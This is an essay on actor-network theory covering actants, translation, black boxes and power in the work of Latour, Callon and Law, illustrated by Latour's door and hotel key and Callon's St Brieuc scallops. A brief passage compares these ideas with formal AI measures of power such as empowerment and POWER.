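# Distributed agency in actor-network theory and formal AI measures of power

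## What does actor-network theory mean by an actant?

In actor-network theory, an actant is anything, human or not, that makes a difference to a course of action. A scallop or a hinge can be an actant. Actants are the basic units of the theory, a sociological approach that explains social order by tracing associations between people and things, including machines, animals, documents and buildings. Michel Callon and Bruno Latour began to develop it around 1980 at the Centre de Sociologie de l'Innovation, part of the École des Mines in Paris. John Law and Madeleine Akrich supplied much of its vocabulary.

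Actor-network theory grew out of the study of science. Latour's 2005 introduction to the theory, *Reassembling the Social*, traces it to an essay he and Callon published in 1981 and to three later studies, whose actors included microbes, ships and the scallops of a bay in Brittany. Sociologists of science were arguing at the time that scientific knowledge is a social product and that no privileged method generates it. Callon, Latour and Law agreed, but they objected that their colleagues took society for granted and used it to explain whatever biology or economics left unexplained. Latour argued that society itself needs explaining, and that laws, laboratories, viruses and boarding passes are among the things that explain it.

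Law (1992), in *Notes on the Theory of the Actor Network*, described a scientific finding as the product of hard work in which scientists fit together test tubes, reagents, organisms, skilled hands, articles and computer terminals. He then said that families, companies and persons are put together in the same way. He wrote that without his computer, colleagues, books and desk, he would no longer be a sociologist producing knowledge.

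Latour argues for counting objects as actants by comparing baboons with people. The primatologist Shirley Strum had watched a troop in which the males had no dominance hierarchy and the animals had to work hard to maintain their alliances. Baboons have only their social skills for this, while people can also use objects, such as a lock on a door or a ledger that records a debt, so they don't have to keep up the effort constantly. Baboons differ from people in many other ways, so the comparison illustrates the point more than it proves it.

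### Where the word comes from

In *On recalling ANT*, Latour (1999) criticized all three words of the name "actor-network theory", and its hyphen. He and his colleagues had used "network" to mean a series of transformations, but readers who knew the World Wide Web took it to mean the instant transport of unaltered information. He objected to "theory" because he saw the approach as a method for learning from people how they put their own world together. The hyphen reminded sociologists of their old quarrel over whether individuals or social structures come first. He mentioned Mike Lynch's alternative, "actant-rhizome ontology", but doubted that anyone would have liked such a long name. By 2005 he was defending the original name, including the hyphen, partly because its initials spell the name of a short-sighted insect that follows trails by smell.

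Latour already had a replacement for "actor" in the term "actant". *What can ANT still learn from semiotics?* (Mattozzi, 2019) credits the French linguist Lucien Tesnière with coining it. Algirdas Greimas, a French-Lithuanian scholar of semiotics (the study of how signs and stories produce meaning), combined Tesnière's grammar of relations with Vladimir Propp's analysis of Russian folktales. He could then describe a story as a series of changing relations between actants, whatever sort of thing fills each position. Latour writes that in a fable the same actant may work through a magic wand, a dwarf, a thought in the fairy's mind or a knight who kills two dozen dragons. According to Mattozzi, Latour was attracted by the chance to write about agency without first settling what kind of being the agent is. Latour and the semiotician Paolo Fabbri tried this approach on scientific writing in 1977.

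Latour (1992), in *Where Are the Missing Masses?*, defines an actant as anything that acts and an actor as whatever people make the source of an action. Sociologists already used "actor" differently, for someone who acts as opposed to someone or something that merely behaves. One of Latour's examples is a sixteenth-century roasting spit in the Hôtel-Dieu, a hospital at Beaune. A small mechanical man, le Petit Bertrand, appears to turn the spit with a little handle, but a hidden stone turns it after a cook has wound up the stone's cord. Stone, cord and cook are all actants, but children who watch the spit like to take the little man for the actor. Latour calls this step from a working chain to a named source "ascription", and he treats it as a further decision that somebody makes. People might as easily have credited the cook or the mechanic who built the spit.

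Much later, in his 2014 Tanner Lectures, *How Better to Register the Agency of Things*, Latour described the same order of events in a laboratory. People who do not yet know the properties of a pad of cotton watch it absorb water on a bench and only afterwards name it "hydrophilic", so they know what it does before they know what it is.

### The door at La Villette

Latour developed the idea most fully through the example of a door. One freezing February day, he found a handwritten notice at the Halle aux Cuirs, a building at La Villette in Paris that housed historians of science. It read "The Groom Is On Strike, For God's Sake, Keep The Door Closed". "Groom" is a French trade name for an automatic door-closer. To explain the notice, he imagined building the door from scratch.

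A wall with no opening keeps out both people and the cold, and a hole lets both in. A hinged door lets people through and can then be closed against the cold. Latour asks the reader to compare two columns. The first lists the work people would have to do without the hinge, which is to break through the wall and brick it up again at every visit. The second lists what they do with the hinge, which is push the door. The difference is the work the hinge does, and Latour says the carpenter has delegated this work to it. He generalizes the method, saying that we can find out what a thing does by imagining what other people or things would have to do without it.

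But visitors leave doors open. The historians have no hope of training hundreds of visitors, so they could hire a porter and train one person instead. A porter costs money that would otherwise buy coffee and books, though, and the door now depends on one bored, underpaid young man, who may do the job well for two months and then fail. A hinge takes little effort after installation beyond some oil, while a porter takes continual effort.

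So the historians replace the porter with a spring. It shuts the door every time, but so hard that people must go through quickly and not follow too closely behind anyone else. Regulars have learned to do this, but newcomers get a bloody nose. Visitors now need some of the skill that the porter had. Latour borrows Akrich's word "prescription" for the behaviour that a device imposes on its users. Akrich had come to such questions through fieldwork on electricity in poor countries. Lancaster University's bibliography of actor-network theory describes one of her chapters as a study of how abilities are assigned to devices there, and how this makes the network around them more stable.

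A hydraulic piston stops the door from slamming by storing energy from each person who pushes it open and releasing it slowly to close the door. Latour's colleagues called this an "obligatory passage point", a position that others must go through to get what they want. The piston also makes the door harder to open. Latour's small nephews and his grandmother could not get in without help, and the door was a nuisance for people carrying packages, who in his account were mostly working-class or lower-middle-class employees. The piston could have these effects without anyone intending them.

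When the door closer's spring failed, though its piston still worked, the occupants put up a paper notice asking people, for God's sake, to keep the door closed. Latour still found the door open when he crossed the hallway. Even when the closer worked, it depended on much beyond the doorway. It could shut the door behind visitors only if maps, roads under the Paris ring road and some interest in the history of science had brought them there. Latour argues that most of the effect people credit to a device comes from other arrangements that happen to line up with it.

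### Symmetry, translation, mediators and black boxes

The porter and the spring are deliberately given the same verbs in that story. In *Some elements of a sociology of translation*, Callon (1986) defined generalised symmetry as a commitment to explain conflicting viewpoints in the same terms, alongside a separate principle of "free association" that abandons all prior distinctions between the natural and the social. Later writers have tended to combine these into the single rule that humans and nonhumans should be described in the same vocabulary. A shepherd's dog and a barbed-wire fence both keep sheep in a field, so an analyst who follows the rule writes "keeps in" for both, then works out how each does it.

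Latour came to dislike the geometrical metaphor of symmetry because readers concluded that they should keep nature and society as two halves and study them side by side, whereas he wanted to dissolve both. In *Reassembling the Social*, he says that he only refuses to decide in advance that people act while things transmit causes. He grants that a two-month-old baby can tell an intentional movement from an unintentional one, but argues that sociologists should follow both in a single story, as the baby can.

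Translation is the process by which one actant redefines the goals and roles of others so that they act with it. For example, tenants in Berlin kept forgetting to relock the house door behind them, so locksmiths made a symmetrical key that, once it has opened the lock, cannot be pulled back out the way it went in. The tenant has to push it through to the other side of the door and turn it again to lock the door before pulling it out. The tenant, who wants the key back, therefore does what the locksmiths wanted and locks the house. Latour admits that the key is not foolproof, since someone can turn it while the door is open, and the bolt then stops the door from shutting. Law adds that translation also lets one thing stand for another, as when a single person or device comes to represent a whole network.

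An intermediary passes on an effect unchanged, so its output can be predicted from its input, while a mediator alters what it carries. Latour counts a properly working computer as an intermediary, however complicated it is inside, and an everyday conversation as a mediator, since opinions and passions may turn it in any direction. A computer that breaks down becomes a mediator, so the labels describe how a thing is behaving at the time rather than what kind of thing it is. Latour regards mediators as the normal case. When something transmits an effect faithfully, he expects the analyst to find the extra work that makes it do so, as with the oil on the hinge.

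A black box is a network so stable that people treat it as a single thing and forget its parts. Law's example is a television, which its owner sees as one object until it breaks, and then as a mass of components and repair visits. Scientific facts can become black boxes too. In *Science in Action*, Latour describes a researcher named Whittaker who writes software for comparing stretches of DNA. The double helix had been the focus of a fierce contest that won Watson and Crick a Nobel Prize, and engineers had worked day and night for years to build the Data General computer in Whittaker's office. Whittaker builds the helix into the program as an assumption and gives the computer little thought, even though the manufacturer's maintenance man has to visit every week.

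### The test for agency

In *Reassembling the Social*, Latour counts something as an actant if it makes a difference to what some other agent does and someone could detect that difference through a trial. Hitting a nail goes differently with a hammer than without one, and running a company goes differently with bookkeeping than without it, so the hammer and the account books take part in those activities. The requirement of a trial rules out forces that leave no trace, and Latour uses it to criticize his fellow sociologists. In his view, a sociologist who claims to know that a hidden force is at work, while admitting that nobody mentions it and that there is no proof of it, has a conspiracy theory.

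This test repeats the two-column exercise and has the same weakness, because the analyst must often imagine the world without the thing. Latour acknowledged that the sociologist Harry Collins had pointed out dangers in this method. The test is also easy to pass. A doormat passes if people wipe their feet, and the test doesn't measure how much difference the doormat makes. Latour does allow for differences in kind. He says things seldom determine an action outright, but they may authorise, encourage, suggest, block or forbid it. He gives no scale for comparing a suggestion with a prohibition.

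A thing needs no mind to count as an actant. Law denies any fundamental difference between people and objects, but he calls this an analytical stance, not an ethical position, and adds that it doesn't require anyone to deny people rights or duties. Latour is more provocative. He insists that the notice at La Villette was accurate and that the groom, an automatic door closer, really was on strike. He also holds that crediting a hinge with "inert force" is as much an attribution as crediting it with a personality. This is still a claim about how to describe hinges, and it leaves open what, if anything, they are like inside. Latour and Collins had a long dispute over whether such descriptions lose something essential by setting intention aside.

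Unlike Latour, AI researchers who try to measure power draw a fixed line between an agent and its environment, assign actions and goals to the agent, and compute a number for it. Empowerment is the most information, in bits, that an agent's actions can carry into its future observations. POWER is an agent's average ability to achieve many possible goals from a given state. Latour's account of the door divides one action among a hinge, a spring, a piston, the visitors' arms, some maps and whoever does the oiling. Before measuring anything, an AI researcher would have to choose which of these, or which group of them, is the agent. Someone at the Halle aux Cuirs could also have loosened or removed the closer, and Latour's list doesn't distinguish that person from the rest.

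## How does a network of people and things make someone powerful?

In actor-network theory, a person becomes powerful when others, human or not, take on roles that suit that person's plans, and stays powerful only while they keep to those roles. Callon developed this account in 1986 from a study of three marine biologists who tried to introduce scallop farming in St Brieuc Bay, on the north coast of Brittany. Within about two years, the three could speak for the bay's scallops and fishermen. They lost this power soon afterwards, when the scallops and fishermen stopped keeping to their roles.

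### Three biologists and a bay of scallops

French shoppers pay very high prices for scallops at Christmas. By the early 1970s the stock off Brest had dwindled almost to nothing, because starfish ate the scallops, several hard winters cooled the water and fishermen dredged all year round. The stock at St Brieuc, further east, declined more slowly. Scallops there lose their coral, the orange roe, in spring and summer. The fishermen believed that customers wanted the coral, so their boats stayed in port for half the year.

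In 1972 scientists and fishermen's representatives met at Brest to discuss how to increase the scallop stock. Three researchers from CNEXO, the French state's ocean research agency, had seen a farming method in Japan. Growers there hung collectors in the sea, where scallop larvae could anchor themselves, sheltered from predators. They later scattered the young shellfish on the seabed and harvested them after two or three years. But the Japanese farmed a different species, and nobody knew whether the method would work in France. Fishermen at St Brieuc had seen only the adults that came up in their dredges, and scientists had taken little interest in the animal.

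Callon divides what the researchers did next into four "moments", which can overlap. In the first, problematisation, they defined a problem in a way that made them indispensable. In their reports they asked whether the local species, *Pecten maximus*, anchors itself, and they described everyone with a stake in the answer. They wrote that the fishermen chased quick profits but understood their long-term interests, that scientific colleagues knew nothing about scallops but wanted to learn, and that the scallops would survive and multiply if they had shelter. They described themselves as basic scientists who also hoped to make the fishermen's lives easier. On this account nobody could get what they wanted without finding out how scallops anchor, so the research programme became an obligatory passage point. This was true only on paper, because the researchers had written down everyone else's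 wishes for them.

The next moment is interessement, a French word that Callon traces to the Latin for "to be between". One actor interests another by putting something between it and whoever else might claim it. The researchers did this physically with the larvae. They hung lines of collectors between floats, and each collector held a support inside a bag of fine netting. Water and larvae could pass through the netting, but predators such as starfish could not get in, and the young scallops could not get out. The bags also protected the larvae from the currents that carried them off and from the fishermen's dredges. To interest people, the researchers used talk and documents. They showed the officials of the fishermen's organizations curves of the falling stock alongside the impressive results from Japan, and told colleagues that a full review of the literature had found nothing on the subject.

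A device like this can fail to attract anyone, so Callon treats enrolment, in which the others accept their roles, as a separate moment. The larvae were the hardest to enrol. Of six towlines, four worked properly until other things interfered. Larvae anchored better in the innermost parts of the bay, where tidal currents were weakest, and more of them anchored within five metres of the sea floor. Parasites and other visitors moved the lines and tangled the collectors, and the larvae let go at the slightest disturbance. Larvae also developed more slowly on straw, broom or vegetable horsehair, which packed too tightly for water to circulate. Callon describes all this as negotiation with the scallops, and says the researchers were ready to make any concession.

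Colleagues were easier to enrol. They accepted that the larvae had anchored in significant numbers, provided the three researchers acknowledged earlier work that had predicted the anchoring. The researchers agreed, remarking drily that every real discovery has forgotten precursors. The fishermen's delegates watched with amusement and were ready to accept whatever the specialists concluded.

In mobilisation, a few come to represent many. About a hundred larvae had anchored, and the researchers took them to represent all the scallops in the bay. Callon compares counting the anchored larvae to counting votes. Similarly, a handful of elected delegates represented the fishermen, and a few specialists at conferences represented their whole profession. The researchers turned their counts of larvae into tables and curves that a person could carry into a room. In November 1974, in an amphitheatre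 at the Oceanographic Centre in Brest, three men spoke on behalf of the scallops, the fishermen and the specialists.

Callon calls the symmetry between scallop larvae and voting fishermen perfect. The two cases are alike in that a biologist with a sample of larvae and a delegate elected by a few fishermen both have to worry whether the rest will behave like the few. They are less alike when it comes to consent, because fishermen who vote know they are choosing a spokesman and can choose another next time, while larvae that attach to a net don't choose anyone.

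### How the alliance failed

The researchers put out their collectors again in the following years, but the nets stayed empty. They blamed water temperature, unexpected currents, predators and disease. Meanwhile, the scallops from the first year's larvae were growing on the bottom of the bay, in an area protected by a concrete belt. One Christmas Eve, a crowd of fishermen dredged them up, ignoring the long-term plan that their own delegates had approved. The researchers' colleagues, their laboratory director and the organizations that had agreed to fund the experiment became sceptical.

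The biologists' influence shrank as the behaviour of the larvae and the fishermen changed. Callon reports no change in the biologists' training or posts between the meeting in Brest and the empty nets. He concludes that understanding a power relationship means describing how actors are defined, tied together and kept faithful to their alliances. The researchers did not lose everything. They altered the collectors and began a large campaign to educate the fishermen, and Callon notes that ten years after the 1972 conference there was certified knowledge about the scallops, a community of specialists and an organized group of fishermen with privileges to defend.

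Callon tells the story from the researchers' side, which affects who appears powerful. The funders and the laboratory director could presumably have stopped the project at any time, but they enter the story only when they begin to have doubts, so it leaves out their power until they come close to using it.

### Commands that other people carry out

Latour (1986) argued in *The power of associations*, published in the same volume as the scallop study, that power in general is a consequence of collective action and so cannot be its cause. He began with a paradox. Someone who merely has power is powerless, because nothing happens, but when someone exerts power, other people perform the action. For example, Amin Gemayel, the president of Lebanon during its civil war, officially had power over the country but could find few people to act on his orders. Saying that a general took a city because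 he was powerful only repeats that many soldiers did what he told them.

He then contrasted two models of how a command travels. In the diffusion model, a powerful source gives the command a push and it keeps moving until something slows it down, so only the friction, such as ignorance, laziness or resistance, needs explaining. In the translation model, the command has no momentum of its own. Each person who receives it may drop it, change it, ignore it or pass it on for reasons of their own, as a rugby ball moves only because each player does something with it. Obedience then needs as much explaining as refusal. The first person in the chain matters no more than the others, and nobody can save up the energy that moves the command along.

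The raid on the scallop reserve shows how the diffusion and translation models differ. On the diffusion model, the delegates' decision reached the fishermen, who broke it out of greed. On the translation model, the plan had reached only the delegates, who lost little by agreeing to it. The fishermen would have had to leave a valuable catch on the seabed at the most profitable time of the year, and the researchers had done very little to make that worthwhile. The researchers' later education campaign was an attempt to do so.

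Law (1991) argues in *A Sociology of Monsters*, a collection he edited, that no person, class or gender can "have power" unless a set of relations stays in place. Latour's chapter in the collection includes a small example from the career of Louis Pasteur. In August 1864 Pasteur wrote to the Minister of Public Education to ask for 2,500 francs. He began with the value of wine exports under a trade treaty with England, then complained that the best treatise on wine was more than sixty years old. He ended with the microscopic plant that he considered the only cause of fermentation, which he wanted to study on a trip of about six weeks to the wine regions. Pasteur was presenting paying for a study of yeast as a way for a minister who cared about exports to reach his own goal.

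Latour calls this a detour and stresses that nothing guarantees a return from it. The minister might have cared more about the silk trade, wine diseases might have turned out to be purely chemical, or Pasteur might have moved on to something else. Latour says the durability of Pasteur's position depended on whether his expectations of others matched their expectations of him. In his view, explaining someone's future domination by the domination they already have leaves out this negotiation.

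A weakness of the translation model is that it describes someone who obeys at gunpoint and someone who obeys out of conviction in the same way, since each acts for their own reasons. Callon partly fixes this by listing the different ways the biologists enrolled their allies, from physical violence against predators to seduction, bargaining and consent without discussion. But the model doesn't require these distinctions, so an analyst has to add them case by case.

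Latour applied the argument to society itself. In the 1986 article he wrote: "Society is not what holds us together, it is what is held together" (quoted in *Vers une géographie des associations hétérogènes*, Tollis's 2012 French translation of a paper by Jonathan Murdoch). If so, a sociologist cannot explain a minister's authority by pointing to the social structure, because that structure is one of the things people like the minister are trying to build. Latour returned to the contrast between diffusion and translation in a chapter about machines in *Science in Action* (1987).

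### How small actors become large

If power comes from other people's actions, it is not obvious how a company or a state could be larger than the people in it. Callon and Latour took up this question in their 1981 essay "Unscrewing the Big Leviathan". According to Lancaster University's *The Actor Network Resource* (2000), they argued that large-scale social phenomena do not differ in kind from small-scale ones. *Networks*, an article in *Radical Philosophy*, quotes their complaint that sociologists, like politicians, change their framework "depending on whether they are tackling a macro-actor or a micro-actor".

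"Unscrewing the Big Leviathan" takes its title from Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651), which explained the sovereign as someone whom a multitude authorizes to speak for it. Callon and Latour kept the idea of one actor speaking for many, but replaced the single contract with continual small translations, in which one actor gains the authority to speak for another. They argued that an actor grows by putting more of its relations into black boxes, so that it no longer has to renegotiate them. A company with settled wages, standard parts and reliable suppliers can put its effort into something new, whereas the baboons Strum studied had to keep renegotiating their relations.

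One of their cases was an electric car. In the early 1970s the state electricity company, Électricité de France (EDF), described a future in which electric vehicles would replace petrol ones and the carmaker Renault would do little more than build the bodies. Renault's engineers then reopened questions that EDF had treated as closed, such as whether the new power sources would work well enough at an affordable price. EDF had seemed powerful partly because nobody had been questioning what it treated as settled.

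Thomas Edison had to bring together people and things to set up New York's first electric power stations. Law describes this in his introduction to the 1991 collection, drawing on the work of the historian Thomas Hughes. Edison's search for a workable light bulb was linked to calculations of the cost of cable and the resistance of wires. He also needed franchises from city councillors, some of whom had close ties to the gas industry, and he once took a group of them to his laboratory in New Jersey to see strings of electric lights across the site.

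Latour (1999) later wrote that what sociologists call the macro-social is a summing up of many interactions, done in some very small and practical place using devices, forms and formulae. The amphitheatre in Brest was such a place, and so is a company's accounts department. A person in one of these rooms can deal with thousands of people at once because somebody has already turned them into figures on a page.

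Law doubts that powerful actors differ from others only in size. He retells the story in which F. Scott Fitzgerald remarks that the rich are different from us and Ernest Hemingway replies that they have more money. Callon and Latour side with Hemingway, but Law thinks both may be right, because enough differences of quantity can add up to a difference of kind. His example is two computers of the time, an IBM and an Acorn, that cost about the same and work about equally well. Once most people own the IBM, its users can share programs and disks, and the Acorn's owners are worse off for reasons that have little to do with the machine. The gap can close, for instance if someone makes an Acorn that runs IBM programs. Until then, being large brings advantages that a small actor can't get by trying a little harder.

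### Control over long distances

Law's own study of how networks extend power, also from 1986, concerns the Portuguese sea route to India. He asked how a few people in Lisbon could affect what happened on the other side of the world. He concluded that they had to send out envoys that would keep their shape and force on the way and come home. He found documents, devices and drilled people especially important as envoys, but each was unreliable by itself. A ship needed a crew who could steer it, and the crew needed some way of knowing where they were.

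Portuguese navigation shows how instruments, documents and trained people worked together. Sailors in the northern hemisphere could tell their latitude from the height of the Pole Star, but it sinks out of sight near the equator. In the 1480s King John II set up a commission to find a method that used the height of the sun at noon. Astronomers already knew how to do this on land, but their instruments and calculations were beyond most sailors. The Portuguese produced a simplified astrolabe for measuring the sun's height, tables of the sun's position for each day of the year, and written rules that a trained pilot could follow without understanding the astronomy.

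Law's case fits the translation model well, since the king could achieve only what the pilots, rigging and tables allowed. But the choice of case is less neutral than it looks. Law studied a successful expedition, and its navigators rather than the people on the coasts where they landed, which leaves the approach open to the charge that it favours winners. The tables also create a difficulty for Latour. Pilots used the astronomers' calculations for years after they were made, so the network had stored the results of earlier work.

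### Can anyone hold power in reserve?

Latour argues in his chapter for Law's collection that people have to keep deploying, repairing and maintaining power. Domination, he writes, "is never a capital that can be stored in a bank". Yet we often say that someone has a power they aren't using. An employer who has never dismissed anybody can still dismiss people, and a central bank has the power to raise interest rates even in a year when it doesn't change them. Formal measures such as POWER also count options that an agent never takes.

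Latour could reply that unused power usually works through other people's expectations. Employees who know they might lose their jobs turn up on time, so the employer's power consists in what they are already doing. This kind of power is easy to explain with the translation model, but power that nobody is thinking about is much harder to explain. The organizations that paid for the scallop experiment could have withdrawn their money in 1974, when by Callon's account the project was going well and nobody seems to have worried about losing the funding. No larva or fisherman behaved differently because the funders had this option. Still, withdrawing the money would have ended the experiment, and anyone who wanted to stop it would have found that useful to know.

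Latour cannot easily reject this kind of counterfactual, because his own test of what a hinge does relies on one. If the test is legitimate for hinges, it should also be legitimate for finding out what a funder could prevent.

His banking comparison also undermines his argument. Money in a bank keeps its value only while the bank stays solvent, its records survive and shopkeepers accept the currency, so a deposit depends on other people's conduct as much as domination does. But a depositor who spends nothing for ten years has purchasing power the whole time, so something can depend entirely on relations and still be available for later use.

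Law takes much the same view in "Power, discretion and strategy", his own chapter in the 1991 collection. He brings back stored power and discretion, which is the freedom to choose whether and how to use that power, and treats both as effects of networks. On this view, a manager really can hold power in reserve, because budgets, contracts, filing systems and subordinates' habits are in place and will work when the manager calls on them.

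This weakens the most quotable form of Latour's thesis, that someone who simply has power is powerless. That is false unless "simply" means that no working network stands behind the person, as was largely true of Gemayel. Latour's claim about explanation survives. Law notes that Latour objects to the notion of power because it deletes the alliances, work and violence that make someone powerful. The notion of stored power deletes them only if the analyst forgets to ask where the store came from and who maintains it. Latour comes close to conceding this. He writes that once an actor has behaved consistently in enough situations, we can begin to deduce what it will do from what it is able to do, and that "power" and "domination" are names for this stability. He accepts power as a name for a result, but not as an explanation of how the result came about.

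Discretion is harder to explain in these terms. In another chapter of the collection, Callon argues that as a network becomes tighter and harder to reverse, its members become so predictable that they no longer have any real choice, because the network acts through them. He says actors can act deliberately only while information remains incomplete and unevenly spread. If this were true of every member, nobody in a perfectly stable network could decide anything. It seems more likely that a stable network constrains some members more than others. Clerks who must process every signed order have little discretion, which is why the person who signs the orders has a lot. Callon's account of tight networks doesn't distinguish these two positions, but we need to distinguish them to know who can change or stop what a network does.

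Others still find the word "power" necessary. Circling Squares (2013), a blog sympathetic to Latour, argues that we need some concept of power to make sense of politics, and that abandoning it over philosophical quibbles is petty. Its author accepts much of Latour's reasoning but wants a concept that doesn't treat power as a substance inside the powerful. Law's idea of stored power is one candidate. In *Ordering and Obduracy*, Law observed that *Organising Modernity*, his study of the Daresbury Laboratory in England, had mostly treated power as productive and given less attention to its unequal distribution. He had become more interested in that inequality in the decade since.

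## In what sense does a device act?

Latour counts both a manager and a hinge as actants, though only the manager has the discretion to decide whether to sign an order. He explained this idea most fully in *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans*, the sixth chapter of his book *Pandora's Hope* (1999). He gives four meanings there to "technical mediation", his term for the part that tools and machines play in action. A device can change what its user is trying to do, or supply part of an action that its user could not perform alone. It can work so smoothly that people forget it has parts, and it can stand in for people who have gone away. A device can do all of this without wanting anything, which is why some of Latour's readers have doubted that it acts at all.

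### A gun changes a plan

Latour starts with two American slogans: "guns kill people", used by campaigners for gun control, and "people kill people", the reply of the National Rifle Association (NRA). He calls the campaigners materialists because they think carrying a gun can turn a good citizen into a criminal. The NRA sees a gun as a neutral tool, and holds that a killer without one would use a knife, though the killing would be messier. Latour admits he has caricatured both sides.

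In Latour's own version, an angry man wants revenge but isn't strong enough to get it, so he makes a detour to get a gun. Latour treats the man and the gun together as a new agent. If the man then returns to his original goal, the NRA is right that the gun was only a tool. If the gun's purpose replaces his own, the materialists are right. Latour thinks it is more common for a new goal to appear that neither the man nor the gun had before, as when the man only wanted to hurt somebody but wants to kill once he is holding the gun.

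Latour calls this drift of goals translation, Callon's word for what the biologists did to the fishermen of St Brieuc, although here nobody has to plan it. The person and the gun change each other. A sporting gun, for example, becomes a weapon when somebody aims it at a person. Latour concludes that neither guns nor people kill and that the actants share responsibility for the act, but he gives no way of dividing it.

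This is partly a claim about psychology, and Latour supports it only with the story. Researchers could test whether people who pick up guns become more likely to want to kill, and Latour accepts that the size of the effect depends on the person's other associations. The story is also less symmetrical than he suggests. Both the man and the gun change, but the new intention is the man's. Latour writes that nonhuman agents can have goals too, though he adds that engineers prefer to call them functions. A gun's function is to fire bullets because a manufacturer designed it to.

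### Who flies an aeroplane?

A chimpanzee that wants a banana may pick up a stick, find it too blunt and stop to sharpen it before going back to the banana. Latour calls each of these interruptions a subprogramme. As the number of subprogrammes grows, it makes less sense to credit the whole action to one participant, and he insists on saying that the chimpanzee plus the sharp stick reach the banana, with a plural verb. He calls this composition. He objects to the headline "Man flies" for the same reason, writing that "B-52s do not fly, the U.S. Air Force flies," because flying takes airports, launch pads and ticket counters as well as planes and pilots.

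In *Where the action is*, the sociologist Werner Rammert (2008) asked who flies 240 tourists to Tenerife in an Airbus. The pilot relies on colleagues in the cockpit and controllers on the ground, and the airline chose the route and the departure time. For most of the flight, an autopilot measures and corrects the plane's height, speed and direction. The automatic landing system sometimes prevents the pilot from intervening.

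Latour's argument shows that a flight needs many contributors, but plenty of these, including the fuel and the ticket counter, don't steer it. Rammert's account is more informative because he also notes that some contributors can overrule others, which we need to know to predict where the plane will go when the pilot and the software disagree.

### The projector and the speed bump

People treat most of these contributors as black boxes, so they rarely notice them. Latour describes an overhead projector much as Law described a television, but he pays more attention to how many objects are involved at each stage. During a good lecture nobody thinks about the projector, so it counts as zero. When it fails, it becomes one object that somebody has to deal with. Once repairers open it, it becomes a lens, a bulb and other parts that can fail separately, and the repairers count too. After the repair,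 the count returns to zero. Latour calls this reversible black-boxing and divides it into seven steps, from unrelated components to a single thing that nobody notices.

Latour uses the projector to argue that a silent thing still acts, since it brings into the lecture the work of the people who ground its lens and chose its bulb. He asks his readers to imagine how many people would appear if every object in the room broke, and which forest they should trace the wood back to. The number of actants present is therefore very hard to state, because it changes when a bulb burns out.

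A device can also carry on an action after the people who began it have left. Latour's example is a campus speed bump, which the French call a "sleeping policeman". A driver who might have slowed down to avoid endangering students now slows down to protect the car's suspension. The university's chancellor sees that the cars are slow and doesn't mind why. Latour calls this delegation. The engineers built the instruction into the road in concrete instead of using signs and warnings.

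He compares delegation with fiction. A novel can take its reader to Dublin in June 1904 while the reader stays in an armchair, but a passenger on a flight to São Paulo can only be on the plane. The people who designed and planned the flight are mostly elsewhere, yet their past work still moves the passenger. The speed bump likewise works night and day with no engineer or policeman present.

Latour says that some, but not all, of a policeman's characteristics pass into the pavement. The speed bump lacks a policeman's judgement, so it jolts an ambulance as hard as it jolts any other vehicle, whereas a policeman would wave the ambulance through. Drivers also can't negotiate with the bump, which the chancellor may usually consider an advantage.

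### The hotel key and its weight

Latour had already worked through a longer example in his chapter for Law's 1991 collection. European hotels often attach a heavy weight to each room key so that guests will leave it at the front desk. Latour calls the behaviour the manager wants from guests a programme of action, and any other behaviour, such as taking the key on a tour of the city, an anti-programme. He then follows the manager's attempts to get keys returned, one at a time, and records how many guests switch between the two.

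At first the manager only wishes that guests would leave their keys at the front desk, and none of them do. He asks aloud and wins over some of them. Then he puts up a sign, "Please leave your room key at the front desk before you go out". It works on scrupulous guests who can read the language, and the word "please" is there for people who respond to politeness. It has no effect on careless guests or those who can't read it. Finally he adds a metal weight to each key. The weight makes pockets bulge and drags down handbags, so nearly everybody is glad to hand the key over, whatever their manners or native language. The manager regards the few who still keep their keys as hopelessly dishonest or exceptionally absent-minded.

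Latour points out that the manager's order has changed. Guests were first asked to return a key, but they end up getting rid of an awkward lump of metal. The manager has had to change as well, since he needed an inventor, a supply of weights and some patience. Latour plots these changes on two axes. Association shows how many people and things have joined the programme, and substitution shows how far the manager has had to alter it. He can't attract more of them without altering the programme further.

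The hotel and its guests can keep countering each other. If a guest breaks the ring that joins the key to the weight, the hotel can solder the next one. A manager who wanted to lose no keys could post a guard at every door to search people, but he would probably drive guests away, so he accepts the loss of a few keys.

Latour then imagines a manager who tires of asking and relies on the weights alone, without signs. A few more guests return their keys, and the rest carry key and weight around the city. Latour takes this to show that power belongs to the whole chain of people and things and to none of its members alone. But he also says that guests who hand in a heavy key don't do so because they read the sign, so it is odd that the weight works so badly without one. The story is invented, but a hotel could test it by taking down its signs for a month and counting the missing keys.

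The hotel manager changes the object, but a company can also change its customers to suit the object. In the same chapter, Latour retells the history of the Kodak camera in 36 numbered versions, using the work of the historian Reese Jenkins. In the mid-1880s George Eastman's company had a flexible roll film that professional photographers disliked because it was delicate and gave worse results than glass plates. Eastman turned to amateurs, who found existing cameras too hard to use. The company made them a simple camera that cost 25 dollars and took 100 exposures, and it developed the pictures for them. By 1899 it had sold hundreds of thousands of cameras. Latour says that by then customers had little choice but to go to an Eastman shop, although the project could easily have failed at many earlier stages.

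### Does acting require an intention?

In all these examples, people do the wanting. The manager wants his keys back, the chancellor wants slow traffic and Eastman wants sales. So a critic can accept everything Latour writes about guns and key weights and still call them tools that people use to act, arguing that acting involves intending to bring something about.

Devices can do things nobody intended. Whoever fitted the door-closer at La Villette presumably didn't mean it to keep out Latour's grandmother. Brey (2005), a philosopher of technology, describes a realist position in which a device's influence belongs to the device itself and can't be reduced to the actions of the people who make, regulate or use it. He lists the hotel key among the examples that seem to support this position. These examples show that human intentions don't account for everything a device does, but not that the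 device has intentions.

Latour goes further and says that intention is a property of institutions and their apparatus, not of people or devices. He writes that a gunner abandoned without a gun is still human but no longer a soldier. Many intentions do depend on institutions, since nobody can intend to cash a cheque in a world without banks. But some don't, because an abandoned gunner can still set out to find water.

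The most famous attack came from two sociologists of science who shared many of Latour's starting points. Collins and Yearley (1992) named their paper *Epistemological chicken* after the game in which players run across a road in front of cars and the last to cross wins. They thought that each new school in the sociology of science was trying to be more daring than the one before, and that Callon and Latour had gone too far. Collins had made his name by studying how scientists settle disputes, which a sociologist can't do by simply taking scientists' word about nature. He and Yearley thought Callon did just that in his study of scallops. A sociologist can talk to fishermen and understands a good deal about how people behave, but Callon's knowledge of larvae came from biologists. When he wrote that the larvae would not anchor, they argued, he was either repeating the biologists in livelier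 language or doing amateur biology himself. On this argument, generalised symmetry sounds radical but puts scientists back in charge of describing nonhumans.

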